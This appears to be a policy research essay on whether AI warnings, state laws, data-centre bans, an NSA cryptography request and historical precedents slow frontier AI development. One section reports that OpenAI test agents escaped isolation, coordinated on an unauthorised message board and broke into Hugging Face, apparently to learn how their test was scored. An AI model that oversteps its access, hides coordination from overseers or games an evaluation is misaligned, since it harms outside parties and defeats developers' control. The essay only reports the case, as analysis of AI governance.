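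In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that forbade the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to replace much of it with wording close to California's. In both states, the people who warned about AI got a law without the provision most likely to delay a model.

Governments have since loosened or put off other rules. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. Those rules cover deployment, so delaying them changes little for the companies training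 frontier models.

### Local bans on data centres

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, and local officials can refuse to let them build one. By October 2026, nearly 500 American communities had passed bans or pauses. In *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, Davis and Olson (2026) count 173 new moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025. New York State paused the largest new data centres for a year, and Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new grid connections while officials audited the projects.

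Two organisations have tried to measure the effect, with very different results. Data Center Watch found that local opposition had blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than half of the large projects it had started tracking that quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reported even more in the first quarter, with 75 projects worth about $130 billion.

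SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centres, checked each project in places with moratoriums. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that of about 21 gigawatts planned in those places, only 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, would probably be late. The firm expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Even if all the late capacity had been due that year, it would be 6% of the total, or about three weeks' worth of building.

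#### Why the counts differ

Suppose a developer announces a $5 billion campus, asks the county to rezone a field, and withdraws when residents object. Data Center Watch would count this as a blocked project worth $5 billion. SemiAnalysis would probably never have counted it, because a project with no equipment on order and no agreement to draw power from the grid is unlikely to open on time anyway.

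Many such projects exist only as plans. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, give the example of Texas, where companies had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large loads, mostly data centres, to a grid whose highest demand ever was about 85 gigawatts. They consider 311 gigawatts of the requested load to be phantom demand.

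The moratoriums also tend to be in places where nobody was building. At least four Indiana counties had passed one by April 2026, and SemiAnalysis knew of no data centres there and only early-stage proposals. Maine would have become the first state with a complete ban if the governor hadn't vetoed it, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes the same pattern in Harpersville, Alabama, which passed a six-month moratorium without having received a proposal, and in Independence County, Arkansas, which passed one that runs through 2031.

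The two counts are harder to compare because one is in dollars and the other is in gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues mention a 1.2-gigawatt project in Texas that will cost more than $10 billion. At that price, $68 billion would buy about 8 gigawatts, more than three times the capacity SemiAnalysis expects to be late. But some developers include chips in their announced prices, and chips cost far more than the building, so the real capacity could be much lower.

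SemiAnalysis's audit leaves things out as well. It covers only places with moratoriums, and it excludes a pause by the Texas environmental regulator. Opponents can also delay a project where there is no moratorium, by objecting to its permits. The best example is a campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico:

1. The developers planned two gas-fired power plants on the site, each just small enough to avoid the stricter rules for major polluters.
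2. The state's environment department doubted that the plants would stay under the limit. It received about 7,155 comments, ordered a public hearing and put off its decision by three months.
3. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still needed a new gas pipeline.
4. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review of the route.

In June 2026 Oracle still expected to deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect it to have power until 2029. They write that organised opposition slowed every step, though the developers' own choices clearly helped the opposition.

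Both organisations have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and charges for its detailed reports on the political risks to data centres, which would attract fewer customers if opposition did not matter. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to technology companies and investors, and has publicly staked its reputation on a boom. Its *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) predicts more than 50 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide in 2027 and disputes an investor's estimate of only about 25.

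SemiAnalysis is more believable on what will open in 2027, because it checks filings and satellite images, and a half-finished building is strong evidence that a project is going ahead. Data Center Watch gives a better idea of how widely people object, but its number doesn't measure computing power that AI companies have lost, since a developer turned away by one county can try another.

#### The outlook for 2028

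Bans do the most harm to projects that have not started construction, so their effect could grow. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) write that builders had started work on about three quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states. They expect another 62 gigawatts in the United States in 2028, but most of the sites for it were still undeveloped land in November 2026. They call a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk.

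Two days after they published this, voters in ten states rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Khanna (2026), in *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. Democrats who had promised to pause or rein in data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, expects pauses in some of the largest markets but not the end of the boom. The 41% is the share of planned data centres that the new governors could pause, and nobody yet knows how much of it they will pause, or for how long.

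AI shares fell sharply the same week, in a crash that wiped out about $3 trillion, and Trump blamed the election. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) disagree in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, noting that AI shares were already falling in October, after the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. The election may well have set off the worst day, but investors would have had less reason to panic about regulation if they had expected the spending to pay for itself.

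### Power bills, water and noise

Very little of this opposition is about the dangers that AI researchers warn of. TechSpot lists electricity, water and land as the main disputes. Khanna adds pollution and deals that officials struck without consulting the public. The ballot measures that Data Center Watch tracked dealt with zoning, noise, energy, water and tax breaks. Fortune (2026) quotes a resident who complained that the local utility's customers would pay for the developer's new infrastructure.

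Some opponents may be more worried about AI than these lists suggest. A county board has no say over what a model can do, but it can reject a building for its noise or water use, so someone who fears AI has good reason to talk about the water. Warnings about AI may also have made people less willing to tolerate the inconvenience. There is no good evidence of how common either is. The simplest reading is that data centres would annoy their neighbours whatever they were used for, and that most of the bans would exist even without warnings of catastrophe.

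Opposition is also only one cause of data centre delays. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a February estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the projects due worldwide that year could be delayed, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. SemiAnalysis rejects the estimate for the United States, saying that Sightline counted too many speculative projects and missed much of the real construction. SemiAnalysis changed its own forecasts for North America by less than 5% over the six months to June 2026.

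### How much a shortage of computing power would slow AI

Delays in building data centres slow AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the figure.

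*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so training a model of a given ability takes about a sixth as much computing as it did the year before. The computing used to train the largest models has also grown about fourfold a year. Multiplied together, these give a yearly gain of about 24-fold, with algorithms contributing a little over half on a logarithmic scale.

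With these figures it is possible to estimate what a shortage would cost. Suppose that algorithms improve $a$-fold a year, computing power grows $c$-fold, and a share $s$ of the expected computing power never arrives. If algorithms go on improving at the same rate regardless, the lasting delay in years is

$$d = \frac{-\ln(1-s)}{\ln a + \ln c}$$

But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If algorithms cannot advance beyond what the available computing power allows, all progress is delayed until the missing computing power is replaced, and the denominator is just $\ln c$.

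| Computing power missing | Delay if algorithms improve regardless | Delay if algorithms have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| 20% | 4 weeks | 2 months |
| 41% | 2 months | 4½ months |

The first row corresponds to SemiAnalysis's late projects and the last to a pause by every new governor who could order one. Both rows overstate the delay, because companies would still have all their existing data centres and late projects can still be finished. The truth is probably closer to the right-hand column than Kaplan's emphasis on algorithms might suggest, since Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage could also hit some companies much harder than others.

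On these numbers, the bans in force by October 2026 would delay frontier AI by a couple of weeks at most. A long freeze in Texas and several other large states could delay it by months, longer than any of the AI laws has. Support for such a freeze would come mostly from voters concerned about their electricity bills.

Kaplan's account also shows a weakness in the American laws. California and New York apply their strictest rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models may fall below the threshold, depending on which operations the states count. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and will cover more of them. As algorithms improve, any fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models.

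### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

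OpenAI admitted in an August report that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A two-week halt in reinforcement learning followed the break-in. If the length of tasks OpenAI's models can handle doubles at the rate METR estimates, that halt alone would make those tasks at most about 8% shorter than they would otherwise have been.

OpenAI also limited what most customers could do with GPT-6 Astra, the model it released soon afterwards. It rated the model's hacking abilities "critical" and planned to let only trusted testers use the strongest ones at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

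Earlier warnings that AI agents might escape their developers' control may have helped OpenAI's managers recognise how serious the break-in was. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that this and other breaches led some technology and government leaders to call again for curbs on AI. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Unlike the warnings in open letters, this claim concerns a specific attack on a specific victim, so a court can weigh it.

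### The cryptography request

Discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI led to the US government's request to stop cryptography research. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and they told the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google had made similar but lesser progress, and that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

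This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. The Trump administration privately asked the companies to pause, and the matter stayed secret for months. On 2 December 2026 the NSA publicly urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that relies on different mathematics and does not have these weaknesses.

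#### Who complied

In one of the first reports, on 6 December, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

A Reuters story from later that weekend, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), is more definite. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's research stopped in November, and one of the two sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the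 joint statement. The sources are anonymous, but nothing the companies have published contradicts them, and all three companies most likely complied.

#### What the pause cost

One of the sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause had already used up about two thirds of the American lead in this kind of work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects the effort to fail because foreign companies can do the research that Americans are not allowed to do.

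Stopping the search for flaws also hurts defenders. According to the joint statement, finding weaknesses early gives people time to replace the encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new kind in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Cryptographers and AI researchers complained that the leading American companies had stopped looking for flaws just when everybody wanted to know which algorithms were still safe. But each new flaw is dangerous until people have switched, which will take most organisations years. The case for waiting is strongest if the companies can keep their existing findings secret.

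The pause covers what researchers do with the models but does not stop the models from getting better at mathematics. Since the weaknesses turned up in routine tests of new models, a more capable general model will probably be better at finding them even if nobody trains it for that. This may be why the NSA is considering stricter rules. According to Reuters' sources, these could include security clearances for AI industry workers doing sensitive cryptography work, a requirement to show the NSA any important finding first, and limits on what customers can do with commercial models. Reuters could not find out whether the rules would be formal requirements.

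### Requests compared with warnings

Companies ignored the request in the 2023 pause letter, but stopped some of their work on the two occasions in 2026.

| | Pause letter, 2023 | OpenAI's training pause, 2026 | Cryptography request, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Researchers and public figures | OpenAI's own management | The US government |
| Made in public | Yes | No; announced afterwards | No; reported afterwards |
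| Work to stop | All training beyond GPT-4, at every laboratory | Some training of OpenAI's newest models | Research into weaknesses in encryption |
| Evidence | Arguments about future systems | A break-in by OpenAI's own agents | Weaknesses the companies had found themselves |
| Result | No pause | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Pauses at three companies, nearly two months at Anthropic |

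The cryptography request was easy to grant because breaking encryption earns an AI company almost nothing and its researchers can work on something else. Complying with the pause letter would have meant giving up the work that the companies' investors were funding. With only three companies involved in the cryptography request, the government could also ask each of them directly, and none had to fear that an American rival would continue the work.

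The evidence was also much harder to dispute than it had been at the time of the pause letter. OpenAI could not deny that its agents might attack someone, and Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves reported the flaws in encryption to the government. A company that doubted the letter in 2023 could point out that GPT-4 had done nothing similar.

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company that may need the agency's goodwill for its next release has a strong reason to agree to its requests, whatever the law requires. Sam Altman, who had criticised the pause letter, said on a podcast that it was up to the government to decide who may see such work.

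These differences all point the same way, so three cases cannot show which mattered most. A broad request from the government or a narrow one from outside scientists would help separate their effects, but AI has not yet had a clear example of either. The dates do show that the cryptography pause came before the public warning. Anthropic had been holding back since October, and the NSA went public in December, sooner than the companies had expected.

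## How far the biotechnology and nuclear cases carry over to AI

People who want to slow AI often argue from history:

1. People have slowed some valuable technologies because they were worried about harm.
2. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that made slowing them possible.
3. So people can slow AI too.

One real exception is enough to refute the claim that nobody can ever hold back a useful technology, even if the exception doesn't resemble AI. Forecasting what will happen with AI does require cases that resemble it. Refuting the claim also doesn't establish how much slowing is possible. Companies stopped some AI work for weeks in 2026, so history matters mainly for judging whether anyone could slow the field for years.

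### The precedents for restraint

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that restraint is common, in reply to the many people worried about AI who used to dismiss the idea of slowing it. It lists valuable technologies that people seem to have held back over safety or ethics. For example, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, and this restraint didn't require a treaty.

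Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories would produce "a decent slow-down", but admitted having little evidence. The guess has been partly tested since September 2026, when the heads of four leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace. The delays that followed have lasted weeks.

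AI Impacts looked for more evidence. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for the three cases it has investigated:

| Technology | Value given up | Main obstacle |
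|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (here, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition and accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards take the blame for harm but not for delay |

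These values are for society as a whole, which weakens the first step of the argument. A vaccine maker, for example, would not have earned trillions of dollars by finishing a month earlier. In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) says the biggest reason to doubt that anyone resisted a strong temptation is uncertainty about who could have captured the value.

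This doubt applies least to geoengineering. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost of geoengineering at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to a single large country at tens of billions or more, so one government could gain much more than it spent even if it paid for everything. But nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small, and a government that holds back for that reason may only be protecting itself.

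Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, gives a much longer list in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. They also gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft and weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. English investors stayed away from mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

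Maas is cautious about applying these cases to AI. Countries and companies seem to have found restraint easier when a technology needed many steps before it earned any money, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. Maas thinks these conditions are weaker or missing for AI, and presents restraint as a backup strategy that may not work.

### The case that competition makes AI different

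Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made a general argument against restraint in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He argued that any group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if another group uses it to become richer or stronger, those who refused must eventually adopt it or lose out. He said that technology opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

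Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place in the 1600s and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. This lasted about 200 years. In 1853 an American naval officer arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and Japan soon began to modernise as fast as it could.

Maas counts the same ban as a success for restraint. Both interpretations can be right, since a ban can fail eventually and still delay a technology for two centuries. Japan could keep its ban that long partly because it was an island and hard to invade, as Dafoe's interviewer pointed out. If Chinese models really are only months behind, American AI companies have no such protection.

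Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes at length an essay by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Mechanize argues that people could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas to use instead, but that nuclear weapons had no substitute, and countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. It groups AI with the weapons because AI could raise productivity in nearly every kind of work, and a country without it would fall far behind.

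Drago, who co-founded an AI company that favours tools to assist workers, objects that nobody could disprove Mechanize's claim, because Mechanize can say that any technology people develop offered a decisive advantage and any they abandon didn't. This is a good objection, but estimating a technology's value before knowing whether anyone built it would avoid the problem. Mechanize also has trouble explaining why countries abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, although some of those countries could rely on an ally's weapons.

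Mechanize and Grace hardly disagree about whether some delay is possible. Mechanize concedes that people may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, and denies only that they can forgo it entirely. Grace thinks huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years, but that this could still be worthwhile.

#### When a rival gains from restraint

Grace questions whether AI is an arms race at all, using a simple game. Two players each have ten units of wealth and can pay one unit to build a weapon. If only one of them builds it, the builder takes everything the other has, so building is always the better choice. Grace then adds a chance that building destroys both players' wealth. If that chance is $p$, and stays the same whether one player builds or both do, her payoffs imply these gains from building instead of holding back:

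$$\text{if the other player holds back: } 9 - 20p$$

$$\text{if the other player builds: } 9 - 10p$$

Both players should build when $p$ is below 45%, and neither should when it is above 90%. Between those values, each should do whatever the other does, so they can end up either both holding back or both racing to build.

Grace says the numbers are made up, and human extinction would obviously be a loss of more than ten units. If the loss were 1,000 units, then once $p$ passed about 0.9%, building would no longer be worthwhile against a rival who holds back. In a survey Grace cites, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity well above that, at 5 to 10%. But the 90% threshold for a player whose rival is building would stay the same, because that player faces the same danger either way. In this model, a greater danger makes an agreement easier to keep but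 doesn't give any player a reason to stop alone.

That last result depends on the assumption that a second builder adds no danger. If a second builder raised the chance of destruction from 10% to 11%, and destruction meant a loss of 1,000 units, a laboratory would do better to hold back even while its rival built. So a laboratory's reason to stop on its own depends on how much danger it adds, and people who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about that.

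Many governments seem likely to act as if they were in the nuclear arms race. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that competition between the United States and China will intensify as AGI approaches.

### Six points of comparison

The second step of the argument from history is that AI resembles technologies people have slowed. The table compares AI with those technologies on six features that could make restraint easier or harder. The entries are judgements, and some of the technologies changed over time.

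| Technology | Who pays | Groups able to do it | Visible sites or scarce materials | How soon it pays | Do rivals gain if one party stops? | Do leading researchers agree with the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mostly public funders | Few, but rising fast | Few needed | Years away | Yes, in scientific credit | Yes; they wrote it |
| Embryonic stem cells, 2001 | Public funders, then donors and states | Dozens | Usable cell lines | Many years away | Yes, foreign laboratories | Mostly no; the objection was moral |
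| Engineered viruses | Public funders | Few | High-security laboratories | Little profit expected | Slightly | Divided |
| Mirror bacteria | Public funders and foundations | None yet | Few needed | At least a decade away | Slightly | Many do |
| Nuclear weapons | Governments | A few states | Uranium and huge plants | As soon as they work | Yes, greatly | Divided |
| Nuclear power | Utilities and their customers | A few dozen countries | Large reactors | After about a decade | Slightly | Mostly no |
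| GM crops in Europe | Mostly companies | Dozens | Open fields | After 8–12 years | Yes, but not in European shops | Mostly no |
| CFCs | Companies | A few large producers | Chemical plants | Already profitable | Yes, until the treaty limited trade | Increasingly, by 1988 |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Investors and customers | A handful, with others months behind | Data centres and advanced chips | Already earning billions | Yes, within months | Many do, and keep building |

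AI differs most from the biology cases in who funds it. No public agency funds enough frontier AI to have the power over it that NIH had over recombinant DNA research, so a funding pause like those in the biology cases would do little.

The physical requirements look more promising for anyone who wants limits. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, suggests that rules like those for nuclear technology might suit AI if it poses serious risks, takes substantial resources and depends on equipment that governments can monitor. If dangerous AI turned out to be widely accessible, the rules for genetic engineering might be a better model.

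Frontier AI in 2026 fits the nuclear description fairly well, but may not for long. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. Uranium enrichment has never become easier nearly that fast. Inspectors would also struggle to tell what a data centre is doing. Korzekwa points out that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

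Early profits make restraint harder, because companies can spend them on research and lobbying, and investors come to expect more profit. A commenter on an essay by Jeffrey Heninger, the researcher behind AI Impacts' case studies, argued that a company can train and release an AI system within a year, while a reactor takes far longer to pay off. Politicians would therefore find it harder to win support for strict AI rules.

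CFCs are the main counterexample, since companies were already selling them at a profit when governments agreed to phase them out. But refrigerators could use other chemicals, and it isn't clear that AI has a comparable substitute. Drago hopes that tools that help workers could compete with systems that replace them, as renewable energy came to compete with coal after years of subsidy. Mechanize expects full automation to win because it will be more useful.

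Limits on use might also affect AI less than they affected reactors. Korzekwa argues that when countries built fewer reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper and safer. AI companies could still learn by training new models.

How much a rival gains when one party holds back depends partly on whether the rival can make progress alone. Heninger argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop a technology from spreading, because copying is easier than inventing. If so, a pause by the leading companies would also slow rivals that mostly follow them, once those rivals ran out of things to copy. By then the rivals would have caught up, which is what worries the leaders.

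Recombinant DNA is the closest case to AI, because many leading researchers joined the warnings in both. But the biologists of 1974 agreed on which experiments to stop and stopped them, while most AI researchers who sign warnings continue their work. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo like the one that held back geoengineering research would work for AI, because so many people have already built careers in AI.

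Counting the similarities between AI and the eight historical cases would not settle whether AI can be slowed. Even with only two possible values each, the six features would give 64 combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. None of the cases combines private money, immediate revenue, a military rival and researchers who believe the warning. One feature could also outweigh the rest. If governments come to see AI mainly as a weapon, researchers' agreement with the warning may matter as little as it did for the hydrogen bomb.

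The comparison also relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1950 could have filled in the row for nuclear power with much confidence. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the people who designed the first international nuclear rules as the future of AI does to policymakers now.

On balance, the biotechnology and nuclear cases are similar enough to AI to suggest that governments could slow frontier AI by controlling chips and data centres, or through an agreement among the few leading companies and countries. They give much less support to the idea that scientists or public funders could slow it on their own.

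### Forgotten technologies and lists of successes

Recombinant DNA, nuclear power and GM crops are famous partly because scientists met, reactors failed or shops cleared their shelves. If a few engineers had quietly dropped an idea after a colleague's warning, there might be no record of it. Maas argues that people therefore underestimate how often restraint works. They remember the weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed, and when they hear of an abandoned project, they may assume it would never have worked. People in 2075 may well think this about mirror bacteria if nobody ever builds one.

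Suppose that 100 technologies attract serious warnings, and that people slow 40 of them. If historians cover half of the 60 that went ahead but only a fifth of the 40 that slowed, their readers will know of 30 failures and 8 successes, and will put the success rate at 21% instead of 40%.

Lists of technologies that people held back from have the opposite fault. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching for examples of people resisting a tempting technology, so its list leaves out technologies that went ahead despite warnings. Such a list can show that restraint happens, but not how often attempts at it succeed.

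Many entries also need checking. AI Impacts has investigated only three of its cases and marks the others, including GM crops and CFCs, as plausible. Maas describes a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which need much more analysis. Some may not involve restraint. *Paths Untaken* attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine. Dafoe suspects that many stories of this kind are overstated, and that the winning technology usually had better costs and benefits.

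A fairer sample would start from the warnings, taking every technology that a scientific academy called dangerous in a given decade and finding out what happened to each. It would include warnings that nobody heeded and dangers that turned out to be imaginary. It would still miss private warnings like the one that made Paul Berg postpone his tumour virus experiment in 1971. That warning is known mainly because a public controversy followed.

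### Slowdowns without an accident or a rule

Most of the slowdowns that researchers have measured, from stem cells to nuclear power, came with an accident or a rule. They are evidence about warnings only to the extent that warnings made the rules more likely or changed how people reacted to the accidents.

If a rule would delay a technology by $D$, and a warning raises the chance of that rule from $q_0$ to $q_1$, the average delay due to the warning is

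$$(q_1 - q_0)\,D$$

For example, if a warning raises the chance of a rule from 10% to 30%, and the rule would delay the field by a year, the warning causes an average delay of about ten weeks. The actual delay would be either a year or nothing. Studies of past rules can help estimate $D$, but not how much the warning changed the odds, and nobody has a good estimate of that for AI.

The effect of warnings is also hard to separate from the effect of accidents. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and suggests that the accident may have either changed people's minds or given a memorable example to people who already disliked nuclear power. If the second explanation is right, years of warnings may have caused much of the opposition that people attribute to the accident.

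Geoengineering is one of the few cases in which criticism seems to have held back research for decades without an accident or a specific ban. Most climate scientists opposed the work, which made it harder to fund, and campaigners stopped particular experiments. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an influential atmospheric scientist, published a widely cited paper on cooling the planet with particles. According to Korzekwa, the number of papers on the subject was more than 20 times higher two years later.

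Such a large jump suggests that disapproval had been keeping scientists away, though concern about climate change was also growing at the time. The starting number was also small, and a field can grow twentyfold by going from two papers to forty. If the taboo was as strong as it looks, one respected scientist broke much of it with a single paper, even though nobody stood to make much money from the research.
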